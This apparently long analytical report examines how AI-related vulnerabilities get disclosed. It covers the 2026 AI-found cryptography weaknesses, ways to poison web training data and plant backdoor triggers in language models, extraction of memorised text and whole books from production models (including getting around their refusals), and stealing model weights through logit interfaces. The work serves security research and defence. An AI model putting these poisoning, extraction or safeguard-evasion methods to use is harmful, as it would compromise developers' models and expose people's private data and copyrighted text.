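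Intel promised processors with design changes for later in 2018. Kocher estimated that manufacturers might go on producing vulnerable designs for up to 30 years, because embedded equipment uses older processors long after laptops have switched to newer ones. By July 2018, researchers had also published three more variants, so protection against the original attacks was not enough.

Developers with a flawed training method would probably go through the same two stages. For the invented email recipe, the stopgap could be a filter that looks for instructions in incoming messages, and the lasting fix would be a retrained model. The filter would block some legitimate emails and miss attacks phrased in ways its developers had not expected. Some customers, such as a company whose assistant reads only internal mail, might reasonably do without it. Manion similarly suggested that users weigh the side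 effects of the Spectre patches against their own exposure, which was greatest where several people could run code on one machine.

Retraining would normally be much quicker than replacing the world's processors, but deciding whom to tell would be harder. Horn could start with three well-known chip makers, but a finder may not know who has used a training method and could easily tell only the most prominent developers. If companies A and B heard about the email flaw months before C and D, they could add filters quietly and later advertise that their customers had been safe from the first day. Even then, the flaw might not stay secret, because anyone can test a public assistant. If A's assistant suddenly stopped following instructions inside emails, an observant user might work out why, as observers did with the Linux patches.

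## The December 2026 announcement of weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, whereas most US officials learned of Spectre and Meltdown from the news. The public knows that the weaknesses exist but not which algorithms have them. Cryptographers usually publish far more detail than this.

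### The joint statement

Researchers at the two companies separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, leaves unclear whether they found the same ones. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them and users will have to change algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These standards use different mathematics and are designed to withstand a future quantum computer, which could break older systems such as RSA.

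Both companies reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government had known, although they could for Infineon's flawed keys.

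The companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, about three and a half years later. AI companies are attractive targets and employ many capable engineers, which may explain some of the difference. But an organisation that knows nothing about the flaw can't tell which date better reflects the danger.

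### Official warnings from 2 December

The government gave the first public warning on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. The White House cyber office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA told owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In that notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat".

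The two statements are compatible. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If a secret has to last ten years, its owner should act now even if nobody can exploit the flaw for another five. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) treated the statements as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

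Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest confirmation on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to research Anthropic had published that week. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable.

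NIST (2026) also issued a statement on 3 December, urging organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition. It had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, took this to refer only to Anthropic's published research. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST named no algorithms and did not address the private findings, although it is responsible for the civilian standards. NIST did promise to retire the older standards on a faster schedule.

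### How outsiders guessed the algorithms

The NSA's guidance revealed more than its announcement. In it, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. For systems that could not yet move to post-quantum cryptography, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA did not describe the methods it wanted removed as broken, and had not approved any of them for national security systems.

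Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, compared what the guidance ruled out with what it allowed. Within about a day, he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA might still do as a stopgap. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody had mentioned a big advance in quantum computing.

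Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that it had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He later told them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) calls "not very clear". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one common 256-bit curve was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.

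A list of algorithms to avoid helps an attacker much less than the ROCA researchers' key-checking tool did, because the attacker would still have to work out the mathematics of the attack. The list does narrow the search, and a rival laboratory with a strong model would also learn that the search can succeed, which might help it more than the narrowing.

### Findings that Anthropic did publish

Anthropic has been much more open about weaknesses that do not threaten current systems. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that did not affect any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack versions of AES, a widely used cipher, that have fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one.

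On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The research described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, but Anthropic said the attack lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. The outside cryptographers found the work interesting but did not consider it a threat to cryptography in use.

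Even a weakness in deployed cryptography can be safe to name if few people still depend on the affected part. A laboratory that found a flaw affecting only 1024-bit RSA keys could say so with little risk. Such keys are already obsolete, and anyone who still had one could recognise it by its length and switch to a longer one. The December announcement did not identify any similar feature that owners could check.

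Publication also lets outsiders test a claim. *some notes about anthropics new results*, a cryptography blog post from July 2026, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice, but that a small speed-up is harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. With the December findings, outsiders have to rely on the companies and on officials such as Whitehouse. If the secret attack is practical, the companies could prove it without revealing the method, by forging a signature for a public test key. They could not do this for an attack that reduces the work slightly but still leaves it infeasible.

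### The case for a warning without details

Replacing cryptography takes years, so an early warning is useful even when it leaves out the reason. Operators can act on this warning because they already know what to install. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out NIST's plan in October, identifying both the older standards and their replacements. An operator can look for every use of the older standards without knowing which one has the new weakness. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, so the replacement works on a large scale.

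The warning may also persuade organisations that were waiting for proof that quantum computers would arrive. Whitehouse told them that the NCSC's deadlines "aren't optional". Most users of MD5 and SHA-1 did not switch for years, despite published theory about the weaknesses. It is too early to know whether an official warning without any published theory will be more effective.

### Objections and replies

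The obvious drawback is that organisations cannot check their own exposure. Telling them to replace all the older algorithms anyway is only a partial answer, because they cannot replace everything at once. A bank with one team of engineers needs to know whether to start with its elliptic curves or its RSA keys. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, without the years of planning and testing, in which the changes themselves take down important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, answered that people were reading too much into the advisories and that migration was a strategic priority, not an emergency. His advice is sensible, but people would accept it more easily if they could see the evidence.

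With few details public, rumours spread. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a "messy and confusing disclosure process" and online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether those were affected. Hours after the government's warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer address formats. Around the time of the 5 December statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

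Silence might not have kept people calmer, since Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, shows that speculation had begun by 29 November, before any official warning. Much of the later confusion also seems avoidable. Anthropic's lattice paper came out two days before the NSA's notice, and many readers could not tell whether the warning was about the paper. The companies did not state that the two were unrelated until 5 December. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the government and the companies coordinated their statements that day to calm fears. Both could have published the same few sentences on 2 December without giving attackers any more help.

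The hardest objection to answer is that some governments and companies know more than everyone else. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it could exploit a flaw while others are still replacing the algorithm. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, but nobody without access to classified information can answer that. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but he considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Cloudflare received a briefing, and Britain learned of the weaknesses through its intelligence partnership. Countries and companies without such connections had only the public statements.

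The companies' statement only partly addresses this. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but not a reason to tell one government about them first. One independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reviewed Anthropic's lattice results. Its 21 cryptographers come from universities and companies in several countries, and it advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. If such a panel saw the secret findings, it could tell the public how urgent they were without describing the attack. However, Soghoian understands that the experts who already know the details are sworn to secrecy.

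Telling the government first may soon become mandatory. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), another summary of the report, adds that the rules would limit how far commercial users of AI could search for weaknesses in encryption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the agency's request. A pause at three American companies protects users only if nobody else makes the same discoveries, and the two companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

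### When such a warning would help with a training method

Operators could act on the December warning because one set of replacements covered all the suspect algorithms. Training methods rarely share a replacement in this way. If a finder announced that "some fine-tuning methods" make models leak private data, developers would not know which method to stop using or what to use instead. They could halt all fine-tuning, but most would probably ignore the warning.

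Urging developers to switch methods without revealing the flaw could work if they already had a good alternative that differed from the flawed method in many ways. Suppose a training library offers an old fine-tuning routine and a new one with dozens of changes, and someone discovers that models trained with the old routine are easy to hijack. The maintainers could make the new routine the default and urge everyone to use it for their next model, without revealing which change matters. This would not work for the invented email recipe, because its safe version differs mainly in keeping instructions separate, and recommending that would reveal the flaw.

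The finder would also have to be confident that the alternative does not share the flaw. Cryptographers have spent years trying to break the post-quantum standards, yet Anthropic's lattice research still lowered the company's confidence in part of the mathematics behind them. Few training methods have been attacked as thoroughly. The finder would also be asking developers to switch without explaining why, even though the alternative might cost more or produce a less capable model.

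Even a successful switch would not change existing models. A company that already runs a model trained with the old routine cannot decide from a warning without details whether to withdraw it, restrict it or leave it alone. The finder would have to give that company either a private briefing or a test that does not reveal the attack.

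## Poisoned web data in model training

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Some attackers only want to make the model worse. Others install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by stage. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or look for poisoned behaviour in the finished model.

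Researchers have disclosed two weaknesses to poisoned web data in very different ways. In 2023, one team found that outsiders could change the contents of ten popular datasets, and warned their maintainers. In 2025, another team found that an attacker may need far less poisoned text than researchers had assumed. That finding affects anyone who trains on web pages, and the team published it without a fix.

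### A method with many owners

No single organisation controls the collection of training data from the web. Website owners decide who may post on their pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Dataset maintainers select material from those copies, and developers download the result, filter it and train on it. An attacker who gets past one of these parties may still fail at the next.

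Some maintainers don't hold the data. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the German non-profit's datasets contain only captions, similar details and links to images on other people's websites. Users download the images themselves, often with a free tool called img2dataset. Distributing billions of images would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. But sharing only links means an image can change between the day LAION lists it and the day someone trains on it.

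### Expired addresses and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how to exploit that gap. When a website's owner stops paying for its address, the address expires, and anyone can then buy it and control what every old link to it returns. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some addresses lapsed in that time, so on the day it came out an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

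Poisoning can work with even smaller fractions than these. For each of its targets, the team replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. For 60% of the targets, the model gave a particular image the wrong label the team had chosen. In a second test, a safety filter flagged 90% of the chosen harmless images as unsuitable.

To find out whether people still downloaded the older datasets, the team bought six expired addresses from each and logged the requests. Over six months it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, but its server returned only an error message. In a talk with the same title, Carlini (2023) told the audience that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the past six months had trusted Carlini not to poison them. In 2022 the team also searched two of the datasets for signs that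 somebody had already used the attack and found none.

The second attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can use one snapshot to estimate when an article will be copied for the next, and edit it shortly beforehand. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that this method could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. Limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below those figures.

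### What the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended that they publish a cryptographic hash of every image. The maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. Four of these datasets came from LAION, and the other two were the Conceptual Captions datasets from Google, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset. This may have been the most useful change, because about three-quarters of the requests to their server came from that tool.

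They told researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. They also suggested two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from an edit made at a random time. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would catch much of what they miss at first. The paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either defence. It also gives no dates for the notices, so it is unclear how long the maintainers had before publication.

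The notices did little for people who already had a copy of the data. LAION points out that it cannot act on past releases that circulate through file-sharing networks. The same limit applied later, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024, but anyone still using an old version had to learn of the problem and replace their copy.

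Publication also failed to reach some people who were about to make new datasets. Three large datasets came out after the paper first appeared, and none included hashes.

### What hashes protect and what they break

The download tool hashes the file that the link now returns and discards it if the hash differs from the one the maintainer published. Nobody knows how to make a different image with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker who later buys the domain can't get a different image past the check. The check doesn't protect against an image that was already malicious when the maintainer computed the hash.

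Websites also change their files for harmless reasons. A site may shrink or recompress a photograph, which changes its hash but leaves the picture looking the same. Of the 3.3 million images in the smaller Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, most of them presumably harmless, to exclude the few that an attacker might control. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

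LAION made checking its hashes optional. Carlini and colleagues explained that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Optional checks are easy to ignore. Two face datasets had hashes before the researchers' warning, but when the team examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one per dataset verified them.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where maintainers have left out a standard protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked it. Disclosure was easier because the protection already existed, so the researchers could ask each maintainer for a specific fix.

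### How many documents an attacker needs

Hashes don't help with text from the open web, because nobody has a trusted original of every page. The risk depends on how much text an attacker would have to plant. Researchers had usually assumed this was a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Two members, Davies and Gal (2025), announced the results on 9 October 2025 in a post with the same title.

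The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, where a token is a word or part of a word. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. Including repeats and some runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text, they trained 72 models.

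A hundred documents did not reliably poison a model of any size, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of that length for the same model. The same 250 documents may be enough at every size because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text.

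The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results do not prove that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial model. Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues put the documents into the dataset themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning and safety training that normally follow. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic added that more harmful behaviours, such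 as writing insecure code, might not follow the same pattern.

### The case for publishing at once

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their paper could encourage attackers. They published anyway, partly because the attack was already in the literature and they had not demonstrated one that worked from start to finish. They released no code or data. They also argued that a warning helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Their ethics statement does not mention any advance notice to other developers.

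Anthropic adds in its account that the number of documents was never an attacker's main obstacle. Getting any particular page into the training data is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

Later researchers have given similar reasons for publishing. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can make the poison more effective, so developers cannot rely on adding clean examples to counter it. The paper justifies publication on the grounds that the effect can occur without an attacker and that defenders need to know about it when they audit data. The researchers went further than Souly and colleagues by releasing their code.

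### Filters, comments and later training

The argument that defenders can inspect the data afterwards depends on how well inspection works, and the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones in a set of mathematics problems. Most of the filters they tried caught none, and the best missed more than half. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive data-level defences. Its tests included defenders who knew exactly which attack to look for. *TraceGuard* (2026) calls filtering an arms race, because attackers can make poisoned examples look normal to each new filter. It proposes a filter that looks instead for the influence an example must have on the model for the attack to work.

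The obstacle that Anthropic emphasised may also be smaller than it seemed. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments on pages from Common Crawl, to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments. When the researchers converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived, and 5.5% of the survivors then passed the filters from one openly published data pipeline. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

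0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000. Most of those have no comment section, so on the same figures the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy to automate. Some sites may block automated posting, which would make the attack harder. The simulated comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. An attacker might need many more than 250.

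The effect of poisoned pretraining data can fade after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell to 2.6 points, though smaller models kept more of the effect.

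*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether the same kind of attack can make a model misbehave while it carries out tasks, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the model had completed all its later training. Both rates are higher than the 0.00016% in the 2025 experiment, although each result comes from a single training run. These findings make the 250-document figure less alarming for finished products. But a backdoor that works 1.4% of the time could still be useful to an attacker who can repeatedly send the trigger to an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

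### Whom each team could usefully warn

The 2023 team could write to a short list of dataset maintainers, each of whom could publish hashes without retraining anything. Advance notice made sense because the attack was cheap and needed little skill. A reader of the paper could have started buying web addresses the same day, while a maintainer with billions of links would have needed time to compute the hashes.

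Souly and colleagues had no such list, because their finding was about how models learn from text and no maintainer had a faulty file to replace. A private warning to every developer would have raised concern about poisoning without providing a fix to install. It would also have kept the result from the researchers most likely to develop defences. Publishing without an embargo was reasonable, particularly since the team withheld its code and tested a low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic and the UK institute had helped produce the result and so knew it before rival developers, but that gave them much less of an advantage than early notice of Spectre gave the large cloud providers.

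Someone who discovers a specific route into training data usually has somebody to warn, even if nobody is responsible for fixing the general weakness. About 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample use WordPress, a system for running websites. WordPress's developers could close part of the route for a large share of the web at once by making anonymous posting harder by default. AI developers could remove comments before training, or treat text recently added to old pages as riskier. None of these measures would fully prevent the attack, but together they could make it much more expensive.

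When developers publish their data sources and filters, someone who finds a weakness can see which models are likely to have it and so decide more easily whom to warn. Graf and colleagues point out that publishing these details also lets an attacker test poisoned text in advance.

Neither disclosure did much for models already in use. A developer that had kept its training data could look for images from web addresses that had changed owners, or for documents that suddenly turn into gibberish. But a real attacker would probably choose something less conspicuous. NVIDIA's exception for deliberate poisoning would allow a CVE ID for a poisoned model, but only after someone had found the backdoor.

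## Memorised training data: one flaw reported to many developers

Besides putting unwanted material into a model, outsiders can extract material from it. Models trained to predict text can store passages of it, including people's contact details, and reproduce them later. Researchers call this memorisation. It can affect any developer who trains models this way.

In 2023 researchers found a way to extract memorised text from ChatGPT, gave OpenAI 90 days' notice and sent drafts of their paper to the makers of several open models. Some of them then set the same deadline for a flaw in the interfaces through which companies sell access to their models. The companies could change their interfaces without retraining their models, which made that case much simpler to resolve.

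### How a model stores a passage

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability that it will write a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Such products shrink quickly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a 50-token passage, about 38 words, in which the model gives each token a probability of 90%. The whole passage then has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A model is rarely that sure of each token in text it has never seen, so a long passage with a high probability almost certainly comes from the training data. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check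 whether it writes the other 50 exactly.

Shorter matches are weaker evidence because a model can often guess the end of a common phrase. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it correctly completed 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not been trained on. Nearly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. A developer who receives a report of memorisation can reasonably ask the finder for such a comparison.

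Estimates of how much models memorise range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cautions that these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods. The amount rises with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

### The 2023 extraction study

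In November 2023 Nasr and colleagues published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They tested open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, and "semi-open" ones such as LLaMA and Falcon, for which outsiders could get the weights but not the full training data. They also tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was then selling. In a summary quoted on Slashdot, they wrote that an attacker could extract gigabytes of training data from all three kinds of model.

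ChatGPT had looked much safer than the others. OpenAI had fine-tuned it to hold a conversation instead of continuing whatever text it received, and standard attacks recovered almost nothing. The team then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the chatbot stop answering and produce text like a model that has only been pretrained. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* reports that this prompt made it emit memorised text about 150 times more often. In the most effective set-up, more than 5% of its output was copied exactly from its training data in passages at least 50 tokens long. Some outputs included a real person's email address and phone number.

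The team spent about $200 and recovered several megabytes of training data. This amounted to more than 10,000 distinct examples, according to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. The researchers estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte with a larger budget.

OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers needed another way to confirm that the text was memorised. They downloaded about ten terabytes of internet text that predated ChatGPT and indexed it so that they could quickly search for any string. A long exact match almost certainly meant that ChatGPT had seen the passage in training. This method misses any memorised text that was not in the download, so it probably undercounts.

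### The block and what it left in place

Milad Nasr first noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on another paper. On 31 July the team's first analysis showed that long stretches of the output also appeared in the Pile, a public training dataset. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. It also sent early drafts to the creators of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA, but its published timeline gives no dates for those.

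OpenAI had blocked the attack by the time the paper came out. ChatGPT refused the prompt when reporters tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But the block may not have covered every hosted version of the model. The Decoder could still make a version on Microsoft's Azure cloud break off and produce unrelated text, which OpenAI's own service no longer did. The reporter could not confirm that the text came from the training data. A finder who reports a problem with a hosted model should ask who else hosts it.

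The researchers stressed that such a block is only a mitigation. A simple filter could catch their prompt, but ChatGPT had still memorised a large amount of text, and a quite different prompt might extract it.

Removing the memorised text itself would have required changing the model's weights. The team suspected that OpenAI had trained the model repeatedly on the same data to improve its performance, which also makes memorisation more likely. If so, retraining with fewer repeats would have reduced memorisation, but the new model might have performed worse.

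### Whole books in later models

Later research has shown that some models store much longer passages. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

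Commercial models have more safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the team had to get around the refusals, while Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Extracting the book cost about $120 with Claude and less than $3 with Gemini.

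Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. As a check, the team tried to recover text from a novel published after all four models had finished training. The attempt failed with every model, which supports the view that the text recovered from the other books came from memory.

The researchers reported the flaw to all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, although the paper does not attribute this to the report. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The researchers published in January 2026 but released full outputs only for two out-of-copyright books.

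A model can also hold text that nobody can extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from books in its training data with those for a similar book it had not been trained on. In one comparison, a 50-token passage counted as memorised if its probability was above about 10^-27, because passages from the other book scored lower. No attacker could make enough attempts to extract a passage near that threshold, but the weights still contain it, so a developer who blocks every known extraction prompt has not shown that the weights are free of memorised text.

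### An interface flaw that providers could fix

The 2024 study concerned a secret of the companies' own. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that customers could work out some of the weights of commercial models by sending ordinary queries. At its last step, a language model turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

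scores = W × internal numbers

W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only h independent ways. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and once an attacker had seen two different outputs, a third would add nothing new. An attacker can learn h by collecting outputs until they stop adding anything new, and h indicates how large the model is. Further calculation gives W, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

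Providers did not show customers all the scores, but OpenAI and Google showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score to control the model's output. An attacker could combine these two options to reconstruct the full list of scores. The team recovered all of W for two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

Members of the team had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had a working attack in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting any of its weights and deleted the data afterwards.

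Google changed its interface after the 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published later that month. Both companies restricted queries that combine the two options. The attack remained possible, but Carlini and colleagues had found it ten times cheaper with both options than without. Anthropic had never let customers adjust token scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

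At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the value of h for GPT-3.5-turbo, then one of the company's main models. Withholding it achieved very little, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had discovered the same flaw independently and published an estimate of about 4,096 that same month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They also doubted that providers should fix the flaw, because customers could use it to check which model a service was running and whether the provider had changed it without notice.

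Despite the restrictions, interfaces still revealed other details. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 token probabilities from a single request are enough to identify the number format in which a model calculates its scores. That format is a much less valuable secret than the weights, but the result shows how hard it is to offer probabilities without revealing other information.

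### How well 90 days fitted

The deadline suited the interface flaw. The researchers could list the affected services, and each provider controlled its own interface. The change was small, but removing an option can break customers' software, so some time to plan was useful. A common publication date also mattered, because customers could see each provider's change, and the first change might have revealed the flaw. A much longer embargo would have had little value once a second team had found the flaw.

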